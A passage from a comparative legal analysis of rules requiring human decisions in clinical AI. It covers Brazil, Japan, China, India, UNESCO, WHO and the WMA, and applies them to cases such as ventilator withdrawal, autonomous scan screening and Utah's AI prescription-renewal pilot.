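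The reasoning behind the Japanese notice is also more tentative than its conclusion. The ministry relied on a study led by Kazuaki Yokoyama, a haematologist at the University of Tokyo. The researchers described AI as a tool that presents information efficiently within a process the physician leads, and found that the physician makes the judgement "at least for the time being". They thought doctors should bear responsibility, on the premise that they first receive proper education about AI. The ministry's conclusion omits both qualifications. If software could diagnose reliably by itself, the researchers' description would be out of date, but Article 17 would still reserve medical practice to physicians until the legislature changed it.

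This design leaves several gaps, one of which concerns people who are not doctors. Brazil's definition of a user includes other health professionals, managers and members of the public with a health app, but the sanctions in Article 8 apply to doctors. If a hospital manager set the prognostic system to end ventilation at a fixed hour, the Council could act against a doctor who complied, but perhaps not against the manager. The man with chest pain who stays at home on a chatbot's advice has no doctor, so neither Brazil's duties nor Japan's notice gives him much protection.

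Treatment that cannot wait for a decision is another difficulty. Brazil's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems embedded in medical devices, so the resolution covers an insulin pump that uses AI to adjust each dose. Article 18 makes no exception for the pump, so the doctor would have to read one into the text, as with UNESCO's "always". Japan's notice handles the pump better because it attributes the treatment to the physician without requiring her to decide on each dose.

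A third gap concerns defective software, which the Seoul declaration left to individual countries. Under Article 7 of the Brazilian resolution, the doctor is fully responsible in professional ethics for the medical acts she performs with AI. Article 3 protects her from undue liability for failures attributable "exclusively" to the system, if there is proof that she used it diligently and critically. If a doctor withdraws ventilation after carefully weighing a forecast that a defect made too pessimistic, an opponent could argue that her judgement also contributed to the death, so the failure was not exclusively the system's. That reading would give the least protection to a doctor who followed the resolution by exercising her own judgement. Under a better reading, the failure would be exclusively the system's if the error itself came from the system, whatever the doctor did afterwards, but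 the word "exclusively" makes this reading harder to defend.

The resolution also has inconsistencies like those in UNESCO's text. Under Article 11, doctors are to inform patients of any use of AI, but Article 5 gives patients a right to know only when AI is a relevant support in their care. Article 11 also calls the final decision "human", while Article 18 gives it to the physician. A doctor would be safest to follow the stricter article in each case.

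### Forbidding certain acts

China's rules for online care prohibit two uses of AI but don't describe how a doctor should use it. Under Article 13, doctors must verify their identity before a consultation, and neither other people nor AI software may impersonate or replace them. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally, and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

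A ban of this kind is easier to enforce than a duty to exercise judgement, because an inspector only needs to find out what the software did. The same rules supply much of the evidence by requiring providers to keep the text, audio and video of consultations for at least three years, make the whole process traceable, and give the provincial supervisor access to their data. Article 25 also encourages provinces to use AI to analyse and supervise online care, so software may help to judge whether a doctor's treatment was reasonable even though it is barred from providing treatment.

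The prescribing ban can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose the software drafts a repeat prescription, and the doctor reads it, corrects the dose and signs it. On a strict interpretation, AI has generated a prescription automatically and the clinic has broken the rule. On a lenient one, the doctor issued it in person, and the ban covers only prescriptions that no doctor has considered. The lenient interpretation gives more meaning to the word "automatically" and fits the aim of keeping AI from taking the doctor's place. However, a clinic would have trouble relying on it if the doctor signed every draft unchanged. The phrase "strictly forbidden" would also be risky to test in a dispute, so a cautious clinic would probably avoid such drafts.

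The larger gap is in scope. Article 2 limits the rules to online care, and Article 18 requires patients to provide records with a clear diagnosis and doctors to end the consultation if it turns out to be a first visit. The rules therefore don't cover a woman in intensive care. If a Chinese hospital let the prognostic system end her ventilation, her family would have to rely on the Physicians Law or other general legislation.

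Even online, the ban covers some decisions much better than others, because a list of forbidden acts protects patients only against the acts its drafters thought of. A doctor who accepts the software's suggested diagnosis without thinking has probably not let it "replace" her, at least if she conducts the consultation herself. The prescribing rule doesn't cover that diagnosis either, even though the diagnosis may determine which drug she prescribes.

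A flat prohibition can also forbid too much. China's prescribing ban treats a risky drug the same as a skin cream the patient has used for years, and it applies however accurate the software is. Under a risk-based rule, good evidence might justify lighter review of the skin cream, but the Chinese authorities would have to change the text of the ban. This is a drawback where doctors are scarce. Still, a regulator who doubts that clinics will grade their own risks honestly may reasonably prefer an overly broad rule over one that is easy to evade.

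Brazil combines its rule on responsibility with a much narrower ban. Article 5 forbids doctors to let AI communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision without human mediation. A hospital could not, for example, let a chatbot alone tell a patient's daughter that her mother is unlikely to recover. The article governs how the family hears about a decision, not who makes it. Since it requires only "human" mediation, a nurse could presumably talk to the family.

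### Making oversight depend on risk

India's guidelines set out the broad principle that humans should have complete control of medical decision-making, and that perceived risk should guide how closely health professionals are involved. Human oversight and a manual override should be compulsory for any AI technology capable of causing "severe or bodily injuries".

A prognostic system connected to the ventilator's controls would clearly need an override. The guidelines don't settle whether a system that only recommends withdrawal needs one too. Its maker might argue that the doctor causes the death, not the software, but that argument is weak because a persuasive recommendation can also contribute to a death. A power to override, as under WHO's guidance, also doesn't ensure that a person makes the decision.

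In the Indian guidelines, "human in the loop" does not necessarily mean that a person approves each output. The guidelines say that it gives people a "supervisory role", which could be satisfied by watching the system's general performance. Their glossary instead defines it as a way of building models in which people train, tune and test an algorithm, which a developer could do before the system is used on any patient. A hospital that wants a doctor to approve each case should therefore write out that requirement in full rather than borrow the phrase.

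The Indian guidelines are most distinctive in the role they give the patient. If the doctor and the AI system disagree, the patient should hear both recommendations and make the final decision on whether to accept the system's. In the other national texts, the physician resolves the disagreement. The Indian approach fits the argument that treatment depends on what the patient values, and it lets a patient who trusts a good algorithm more than a tired doctor follow the algorithm. But the patient may have no way of telling which recommendation is right. The guidelines don't explain what a doctor should do if the patient chooses an option the doctor considers harmful.

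The woman on the ventilator can't make that choice. But the guidelines state that a patient's legal representative should receive information about the use of AI, so her daughter, if she has that status, should at least learn that the system recommended withdrawal. The section on research consent adds that AI should not "attempt to make value judgments on people's behalf" without prior consent when it informs significant decisions. A model that counts survival with severe disability as a bad outcome arguably makes such a judgment. The guidelines also state that developers should build in a way to reverse the system's decisions. WHO's similar wording is about taking back control from the machine, but India's is about reversing the decision itself. Because a death can't be reversed, the clause, taken seriously, is a reason not to let a system carry out a withdrawal at all.

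Like WHO, the Indian guidelines leave open who grades the risk, since they refer to "perceived" risk without specifying who perceives it. Brazil assigns this task to the medical institution that develops or uses the system (Articles 12 and 13), which makes a preliminary assessment and classifies the risk as low, medium, high or unacceptable. The institution must consider, among other factors, how much humans intervene in the result, so a hospital could obtain a lower grade by promising that a doctor will review every output. If doctors then approve outputs with little checking, the system is riskier than its grade suggests.

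Brazil combines risk grades with a fixed rule, which limits the harm a low grade can do. A low grade may reduce auditing, but Article 18 leaves the decision to the physician whatever the grade. India's nearest equivalent, a statement that health AI should always have appropriate supervision, is vaguer and only advisory. A ministry that wants oversight to vary with risk would do well to follow Brazil and set a minimum that applies at every grade.

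Taiwan's guideline warns hospitals about over-reliance, and the ministry wrote it to fit the AI Basic Act, which makes each sector's authority responsible for setting risk-based rules. Its problem is a different one, because it covers only generative AI. It applies to a chatbot that drafts discharge letters but not to a prognostic system built with ordinary statistical methods, even if doctors use that system in life-or-death decisions. The reader should check whether a text covers the technology at all before considering how it grades risk.

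### Links to UNESCO and WHO, and life-and-death decisions

China's rules, Japan's notice and the articles of Brazil's resolution cite neither UNESCO nor WHO, and the reference list of India's guidelines includes no guidance from either organisation. Japan's notice came three years before the 2021 texts, so it could not have cited them. For the others, the lack of a citation limits what a lawyer can argue. For example, she can show that Brazil's Article 18 matches UNESCO's health paragraph, but she needs further evidence to argue that it implements the Recommendation.

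India's guidelines nevertheless have a good deal in common with WHO's. India's "complete control" is close to WHO's "full control", and both texts call for monitoring of human values and moral considerations. WHO also appears in the Indian list of abbreviations. Judging by the wording, the drafters probably knew the WHO guidance, so readers can reasonably use it to help interpret a vague Indian phrase.

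None of these four texts has a separate rule for life-and-death decisions, though India's clause on severe injuries comes closest. Brazil's resolution and Japan's notice cover the withdrawal of ventilation because they cover medical care in general, so nobody has to argue about whether it is a life-and-death decision. But they give the gravest decisions no extra protection. Brazil's Article 18, for example, applies in the same way to decisions about eczema ointment and ventilation.

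A Brazilian hospital could add its own safeguard, such as a second physician's opinion before any withdrawal that an AI system has recommended. This probably wouldn't violate Article 19's rule against institutions imposing targets or policies that "subordinate" doctors' conduct. The article doesn't specify to what, but the rest of it concerns a doctor's freedom to reject AI, so it most likely means subordination to the system's output. On that reading, a hospital couldn't set a target for how often doctors must agree with the system.

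## Applying the clauses to five clinical cases

A hospital or regulator usually needs to know whether a clause permits a particular system. The five cases range from a forecast that a doctor reads to a prescription that doctors might never see. The comparison includes three international texts and two national ones: Brazil's resolution, which covers what doctors should do with an AI output, and Japan's notice, which mainly establishes who is responsible.

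| Text | Trigger | Required human act | Exceptions | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Decisions that are irreversible or may be life-and-death; all diagnosis and treatment | Make the final decision | Unlisted ones for life-and-death decisions; none for diagnosis and treatment | People or legal entities, according to their roles |
| WHO | All medical decisions and the running of health systems | Stay in full control, with discretion that varies with risk | None stated, but principles need balancing | Manufacturers, institutions and clinical users |
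| World Medical Association (WMA) | Every AI output that shapes care | A physician reviews it first and keeps final authority | None in the rule; the preamble allows independent "well-defined tasks" | The physician finally, with others sharing in proportion |
| Brazil | Every medical act, including prognosis and prescription | The physician checks the output and decides | None | The physician, except for failures that are exclusively the system's |
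| Japan | Diagnosis and treatment with AI support | The physician makes the final judgement | None stated | The physician |

### How far the system acts

The table sets out what people must do, but applying it also requires describing what the software does. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) on 24 November, proposes a five-level scale for this. By its definitions, the cases fall as follows.

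| Level | Name | Cases at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A bare estimate of the ventilated patient's chances |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A recommendation to withdraw ventilation; a ranking that a doctor considers before giving out a bed |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Utah's prescription renewals while a physician approves each one |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The defibrillator; scans that software clears alone; Utah's renewals once review comes afterwards |
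| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | None of the five |

At A2 the software starts to prepare actions that a person can release, such as a drafted order, and Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorization for that case before release. At A3 the action goes ahead without such authorization at the time, so every system from A3 upwards is autonomous. Other recent proposals draw a line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition between advice and delegated execution, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting an order and placing it as different levels of agency. These schemes are all conceptual, and Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system.

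The scale grades a task and an action together, within a particular workflow, so one product can have two levels. Eye-screening software that sends suspicious images to a specialist is advisory for those patients. If it also gives all other patients a healthy result, it is A3 for them.

The level measures how far the system acts, not how much harm it could do. A system that only recommends ending life support is at A1, while an app that prescribes acne cream by itself is at A3. Someone applying a clause that depends on the stakes, such as UNESCO's paragraph 26, therefore has to establish both the level and the potential harm.

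### A prognosis that supports withdrawal

All five texts leave the decision about the woman's ventilation with a human, and none prohibits her doctors from reading the forecast. UNESCO's and Japan's texts require nothing more of the doctors. WHO's calls for a good deal of human discretion because the decision is so grave, the WMA's calls for a physician's review, and Brazil's calls for the physician's own prognosis.

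If the doctor and the daughter disagree after both have understood the forecast, the outcome depends on national law about consent and representation, which the texts don't cover. The texts also don't specify when the human decision has to begin. If the forecast appears on the screen on the first day, it may influence how hard the team tries for the next two weeks, before anyone formally considers withdrawal. Of the five wordings, only the WMA's clearly covers this early influence, because it requires review before an output shapes care.

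### A ranking for scarce beds or organs

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and twelve patients who could use it. Software ranks them by expected benefit, and the duty doctor admits the patient at the top. Some of the other eleven may die, so UNESCO's paragraphs 26 and 36 clearly apply. It is less clear whether the remaining UNESCO paragraph does.

It is less clear whether the doctor has decided about those eleven. She may never have looked at the patient in ninth place, who dies because nobody offered her a bed. If a death by omission doesn't count as the result of a decision, a hospital could avoid paragraph 26 by having software select only the patients who will receive care. It is better to treat choosing one patient as deciding against the others. The doctor then has to know enough about the list to defend its order, which is feasible for twelve patients but not for several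 hundred people waiting for a kidney.

Organ allocation raises a further difficulty. Allocation bodies commonly rank candidates by a published formula, partly to prevent doctors from favouring their own patients, and letting a person reorder the list in each case could make it less fair. The human determination might have taken place when people debated and adopted the formula, although they decided nothing about any particular patient. A transplant team usually decides whether to accept an organ for its own patient, so a human makes a decision about the person at the top of the list but not about those below. It is unclear from UNESCO's text whether that is enough.

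WHO's call for human control of health-care systems is more useful here. The people who run the allocation must be able to understand and change its criteria, which would be difficult if a vendor's model had learned them from past records. The WMA's rule requires a physician to review the ranking but doesn't specify which physician. Since the WMA also requires physicians to act in their patients' best interests, a doctor who is treating one of the candidates would find it hard to review the ranking impartially. A hospital should give the task to a physician who isn't treating any of them.

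Brazil's resolution probably covers admission to intensive care as a medical act, but it is doubtful whether running a national waiting list is one. Japan's notice provides no answer because it covers only diagnosis and treatment.

### A defibrillator that acts alone

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock within seconds if it detects a lethal rhythm. Many of these devices follow fixed rules that few people would call AI, and the five texts don't apply to them. Suppose instead that the device uses a trained model to tell lethal rhythms from harmless ones.

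Japan's notice accommodates the device most easily, as it does the insulin pump. WHO's guidance also fits fairly well, since a clinician can reprogram the device or switch it off. UNESCO's health paragraph and Brazil's Article 18 permit the device only if the cardiologist's earlier choice counts as the human decision. The WMA's definition excludes the device even then, for the same reason it excludes the pump.

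The need for speed should excuse the absence of a human decision only in some emergencies. Waiting for a doctor to approve a defibrillator shock would defeat the treatment, however many doctors the hospital employed. On a ward where one doctor covers eighty patients at night, approval is slow because of staffing, and a second doctor would solve the problem. An emergency exception should cover only treatments that doctors could not review in time at any realistic staffing level, because otherwise a hospital could qualify by cutting its night shift.

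The definition of A3 helps with advance approval because it refers to acting without "contemporaneous, case-specific authorization". The defibrillator's authorization is case-specific, because a cardiologist chose the device for this patient, but not contemporaneous. If a hospital board let software end ventilation for every patient below a threshold, its authorization would be neither contemporaneous nor case-specific. A drafter who wants to allow the defibrillator but not the board's policy could therefore require case-specific authorization without requiring it to be contemporaneous.

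Advance approval can also expire. A patient who later develops terminal cancer may not want shocks in her last days. If the manufacturer updates the model that recognises lethal rhythms, the device in the patient's chest no longer runs the software the cardiologist approved. The earlier decision should count only while the patient's wishes, her condition and the software remain much the same. Someone should be responsible for checking this. Liu and Liu suggest an "automation scope of practice" that lists what a system may do and under what conditions. They would suspend or downgrade the system's permissions when those conditions are not met.

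### Scans that no human reads

Software already screens people for tuberculosis and eye disease without a human reader. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes its use in sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, a program called CAD4TB scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its main selling point is that it works in remote places without an internet connection or a trained reader. An early validation in Tanzania found an area under the curve of 0.84, which means the program scores a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 84% of the time. In Zambia, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease went into clinical use after a validation study in 2019.

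Richer countries are preparing to pay for similar software. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, in July proposed a new payment category for software-based services, including AI that reads retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

A maker could correctly argue that such software only sorts the people it refers, because a doctor examines and diagnoses them before treatment. For the people it clears, "no disease found" is in effect the final diagnosis, and no human has made it. A state that followed UNESCO's health paragraph could therefore allow unreviewed referrals but not unreviewed clearances. The WMA's rule and Brazil's Article 18 lead to the same result for clearances, and the WMA's rule would also require a physician to review the referrals. Under WHO's guidance, the answer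 depends on how somebody grades the risk. Japan's notice assumes that a physician leads the process, so it doesn't resolve the case of a screening van without a physician.

Paragraph 26 is harder to apply because each clearance carries so little risk. Suppose a programme clears 100,000 eye scans a year and misses a sight-threatening disease in one of every thousand. A 0.1% risk hardly makes one clearance a grave decision, but the programme leaves 100 people a year at risk of losing their sight. UNESCO's text doesn't specify whether to assess risk by patient or by programme. If regulators assess it by patient, a system could do any amount of harm without triggering the clause, as long as the risk to each patient was small enough. Assessing it by programme could extend the clause to almost any software that a whole population uses, even for booking appointments. A regulator who assesses risk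 by programme will need to set a threshold for the expected number of serious harms.

### When no clinician is available

If a district has no one who can read a chest X-ray, a rule that a human must decide may mean that nobody gets a result and people with treatable tuberculosis keep infecting their families. Any resulting death is also a death by omission, but here the safeguard causes the omission.

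Health systems in rich countries have started to make the same argument. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. The argument is weaker in Utah than in rural Tanzania, because patients in Utah can still see a doctor, even if the wait is long. The argument also depends on facts that someone should establish in each place: no clinician can review the result even remotely, the software works on local patients, and treatment is available for those it refers.

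Brown and Yamoah accept that AI could extend care, but they deny that scarcity justifies what patients currently get. In the Tanzanian model, they write, nobody tells patients that software analysed their X-rays or how often it errs, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile networks tell people how urgent their symptoms are with no clinician involved at all. The national AI strategies of Tanzania and Zambia contain no mechanism to close these gaps, and Ghana's is only advisory. Brown and Yamoah propose three conditions for deployment:

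- the patient learns, in plain language, that software analysed her data and that she may ask for human review;
- the patient or a clinician can have a professional review the output before anyone acts on it;
- the patient receives an explanation she can understand, in her own language.

This reply puts conditions on the access argument without rejecting it, and it does not require a human decision for every patient. A ministry could write the conditions into its purchasing contracts without waiting for legislation.

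The right to request human review is weakest for a patient whom the software wrongly clears. A woman who is told that her lungs are healthy has little reason to ask for a second opinion, so the right will seldom help her. Brown and Yamoah first present mandatory human review as the remedy, but their principle asks only for review on request. Mandatory review would rule out screening without a human reader, and even review on request needs a professional somewhere who can do it. They describe their principles as hypotheses and leave open whether override is feasible in poorly resourced clinics.

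A clinic could better protect wrongly cleared patients by sending borderline scans, and a random sample of the cleared ones, to a reader in the nearest city. This would reveal a systematic fault, though not every missed case. Such checks are human oversight but not human determination, so a rule that "always" requires human determination does not permit them as a substitute. The WMA's statement calls for appropriate AI solutions in low-resource settings but doesn't relax the physician's review there. UNESCO's paragraph 36, with its "limited contexts", offers more support for this kind of screening. A ministry that wants it should write an explicit exception that ends when the shortage of readers ends, since cheap software might otherwise become a reason never to train them.

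### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system, run by the company Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days from a list of 191 drugs. Patients answer questions about side effects, and the system checks for drug interactions. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. State and federal law do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

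The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals itself and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards. In phase three, clinicians check only random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, however, reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Reviewing every renewal soon after it is sent might catch an error when the patient has taken only a few tablets, while a 10% sample would miss nine errors in ten.

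The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and says the office must make a new decision for the pilot to continue.

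The published results cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed the rest, leaving about two that neither physician had found appropriate. Physicians thought the system had been too cautious in about nine of the 28 requests it declined to renew. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence yet of benefit.

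A group of drugs becomes eligible for phase two once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, subject to the office's approval. This is stricter than the old threshold of 250 for all drugs together, but 250 is a small number for detecting rare harms. If none of the 250 prescriptions involved a serious error, the true error rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 1.2%, or about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

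Phase one satisfies all five texts if the physician really considers each renewal. From phase two onward, neither the WMA's rule nor Brazil's Article 18 permits the system, because no physician approves the renewal before it takes effect. WHO's guidance, with its sliding scale, is the most favourable to Utah. Under Japan's notice, the physician would be responsible for a final judgement, but in phase three no physician would make one for most patients.

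UNESCO's health paragraph permits the later phases only if the original prescription counts as the human decision. The state doesn't argue this in its letter, but it is the best argument for allowing them, since a doctor did choose this drug for this patient. However, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that each refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun and asked the state to suspend it, but the state refused.

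The Board's argument is stronger. A cardiologist who implants a defibrillator expects it to fire without her, but a doctor who authorises a limited number of refills expects somebody to reassess the patient when the refills run out, so she has not decided on any renewal beyond that limit. The state replies that the system carries out a comprehensive assessment and that patients must still see a clinician at intervals. That may make the renewals safe, but no human would be reassessing the patient at the point of renewal.

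Paragraph 26 is relevant even to routine refills, because some renewals plainly could have involved life and death. Doctronic's list included flecainide, a heart drug that can itself provoke dangerous rhythms, until the state removed it. Failing to renew a prescription can also kill. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting prescriptions. The company has an interest in those figures, and the pilot has not yet shown that it prevents any deaths. Still, if deaths by omission count against a bed-ranking system, preventing them should count in favour of a system that keeps people on their medicines.

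Utah does more to ensure that a person is responsible for each renewal than that a person makes the decision. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if the physician approved only the protocol the software follows. The companies must have insurance or self-insure, and patients keep their right to sue.

The state has since gone beyond renewals. On 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health began to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and those for the next 400 in weekly reviews afterwards. They will then check at least 10% each month. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped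 it from prescribing. There is no earlier prescription to count as the human decision, so the app conflicts with UNESCO's health paragraph as soon as advance review ends, although prescribing a cream that causes redness is far from a life-and-death decision.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, lists several possible long-term models, including one that would license AI much as the state licenses physicians, after training and a monitored "digital residency". Under that model, AI might satisfy a clause that requires only a "licensed" professional to decide, so drafters who want a person to decide should also include the word "human".

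## Establishing what legal weight a clause has

A clause may plainly forbid Utah's acne app and still give nobody the power to stop it. Four steps establish how much weight a clause has:

1. Identify who adopted the text and under what power, which settles its formal status.
2. List the duties that adoption creates, such as a duty on states to report.
3. Look for the same requirement in statutes, contracts and licences that bind the hospital or the software's maker.
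4. Find out whether courts or disciplinary bodies have relied on the text.

A text with no binding force at the first step can still matter at the third and fourth.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and the duties around it

UNESCO's General Conference can adopt conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which states do not ratify. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) requires a two-thirds majority for a convention, while for a recommendation "a majority vote shall suffice". The AI text is a recommendation, and the resolution adopting it asks states to apply it voluntarily, through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required".

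Adoption nevertheless creates two duties, which are binding because the Constitution is a treaty. Under Article IV, each member state must submit a recommendation to its "competent authorities" within a year of the end of the session. The session that adopted the AI text ended on 24 November 2021, so governments had until 24 November 2022. The Constitution does not define the competent authorities, though a parliament or a health ministry would be a natural choice. Those authorities do not have to act on the text. Under Article VIII, states must also report on the action they have taken, and the General Conference considers those reports.

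The Constitution sets no penalty for a state that ignores either duty. A state loses its vote if it falls far enough behind on its contributions, but not if it never reports. The family of the woman on the ventilator could ask their government when it submitted the Recommendation and to whom. The answer might help a campaign for legislation, but it would not oblige the hospital to do anything.

Descriptions of the Recommendation sometimes overstate its legal weight. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), for example, describes it as committing all 194 member states to principles that include human oversight. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and one of the 194, the United States, was not a member when the others adopted it.

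### What monitoring has measured

On 13 December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular algorithm against the Recommendation's principles. The second is more useful to a hospital, which could require a vendor to complete it before the hospital signs a contract for a prognostic system.

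Most of the published activity concerns the first tool. ITU reported that by 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, mainly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, on baseline assessments and action plans, but that implementation was still at an early stage. In Chile, UNESCO also consulted more than 300 experts, civil-society representatives and members of the public, and used the results to recommend changes to the national AI policy. UNESCO and India's electronics ministry launched that country's assessment in February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026).

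A readiness assessment looks at a country's laws, institutions and skills, so a good result does not show that doctors make medical decisions. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that the Salvadoran assessment highlights digital health diagnostics already in public use. Checking compliance with UNESCO's health paragraph would require looking at clinics to see whether a human makes those diagnoses.

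Evidence about companies is similarly indirect. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice*, which gathered information from 3,000 companies in all sectors, found that 44% reported having an AI strategy but only one in ten publicly committed to an AI governance framework. Whether a company has made such a commitment doesn't show whether its systems leave the decision to a doctor.

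The reports that states owe under UNESCO's Constitution could in principle fill the gap, but many states do not send them. UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on Open Science at the same session as the AI text. Japan's National Diet Library noted in 2025 that UNESCO's first consolidated report on the Open Science Recommendation drew on submissions from 77 countries. That is about 40% of the membership, for a text much less contentious than one on AI.

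### WHO guidance and Health Assembly recommendations

WHO's texts also differ in status, depending on who adopted them. The World Health Assembly, where all member states have a seat, may make recommendations to them under Article 23 of WHO's constitution. Article 62 requires each state to report every year on what it has done about those recommendations. The Assembly can also adopt conventions and, on certain subjects, regulations that bind every state that does not opt out.

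WHO's 2021 guidance on AI and its later guidance on multi-modal models belong to none of these categories. WHO published them on expert advice, without a vote of the Assembly, so states have no duty to report on them. A lawyer can cite the 2021 guidance as the considered view of WHO and the 21 experts it convened, but not as something governments agreed to. WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), a report by the Director-General, lists the guidance among the organisation's "key products", alongside disease classifications and planning handbooks.

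That report came before the Assembly in May 2026 as item 12.10. Observers from the People's Health Movement recorded the debate in Committee A on 23 May (PHM, 2026). Poland supported "meaningful human oversight", and Ethiopia asked WHO for practical guidance on accountability. In its statement on final clinical authority, WHPA also asked for harmonised liability standards. The committee then noted the report, which means it acknowledged the report without endorsing it. Endorsement would have added little on who makes a clinical decision, because the report concentrates on data, standards and digital infrastructure and has no provision on that question.

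A resolution from the same Assembly on teleradiology, the remote reading of medical images, comes closer. According to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*, it draws attention to AI in radiology and emphasises the need for clinical oversight. Unlike the 2021 guidance, it has the Assembly's authority, but it calls for oversight rather than a human decision, and only in imaging. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes that none of the Assembly's new resolutions is binding.

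Governments that want more can pursue it in 2027, when WHO's draft global strategy on digital health for 2028 to 2033 goes to the Executive Board in January and then to the next Assembly. According to Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’*, the Board's debate on the plans centred on who owns health data, and a formal global standard on AI "remains elusive". The outline so far does not include a clause on human determination, so a government will probably need to propose one.

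Adoption by the Assembly would bring attention and regular review, but perhaps not compliance. The Assembly adopted a code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad in 2010. Experts have reviewed it three times, and in May 2026 states amended it for the first time. Health Policy Watch reports that experts in the latest review found the code was not working, because rich countries save on training costs while the countries that trained the workers see little investment in return. But WHO says the experts found progress on data, on migrant workers' rights and on including ethical recruitment in national policies. The code seems to have changed governments' written policies and records more than their spending, and a clause on human decisions could easily have a similar effect.

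### The United States in both organisations

The United States took part in the 2021 negotiations on UNESCO's Recommendation as a non-member observer, as UNESCO's rapporteur recorded. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025. Under Article II of UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a member, with a duty to report, until the end of 2026. It never had a duty to submit the Recommendation to its authorities, because the one-year period for doing so had passed before it rejoined.

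The US government announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and considers it complete as of January 2026. It missed the World Health Assembly for the first time in May 2026, according to Health Policy Watch. The Assembly suspended its voting rights for 2027 over unpaid dues, which seems to treat the US as still a member.

This changes almost nothing for a hospital in Ohio, since neither organisation's AI text bound it before. An American doctor can still follow WHO's guidance, and an expert witness can still cite it, whatever the government's relations with WHO. The United States mainly loses influence over future texts. Anyone seeking an enforceable American rule on human decisions should look to state law instead.

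### How a soft clause becomes enforceable

A non-binding clause can acquire force when somebody with legal power adopts its content.

| Route | What creates the duty | Who can enforce it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature enacts the requirement | Regulators, prosecutors or patients, depending on the statute | Covers only the people and decisions it names |
| Procurement | A hospital or ministry writes it into a contract | The buyer | The patient is usually not a party |
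| Licensing | A regulator makes it a condition of a device's or a clinic's licence | The regulator | Depends on inspection |
| Professional discipline | A medical council adopts it as a rule of conduct, as Brazil's did | The council | Reaches only licence holders |
| Negligence | A court accepts it as evidence of what a careful doctor does | The injured patient or her family | The family must also prove that the breach caused the harm |

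Procurement is the quickest route for a single hospital. A contract can require a physician to approve any output from the prognostic system before it changes a patient's treatment, and can allow the hospital to end the agreement if an update removes that step. A state can use licensing to require a human decision, but it may also choose to waive that requirement. Utah has used its regulatory powers to waive requirements for Doctronic.

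A professional statement is most likely to reach a court through a negligence claim. In England, under the 1957 case *Bolam v Friern Hospital*, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* in 1997 that a court may reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis. Suppose a doctor withdrew the woman's ventilation within a minute of reading the forecast. An expert for the family could cite the WMA's 2025 statement as evidence that responsible physicians review an output before acting on it. The hospital's expert might cite the American Medical Association's October framework in reply, which allows oversight to change as evidence about a system accumulates.

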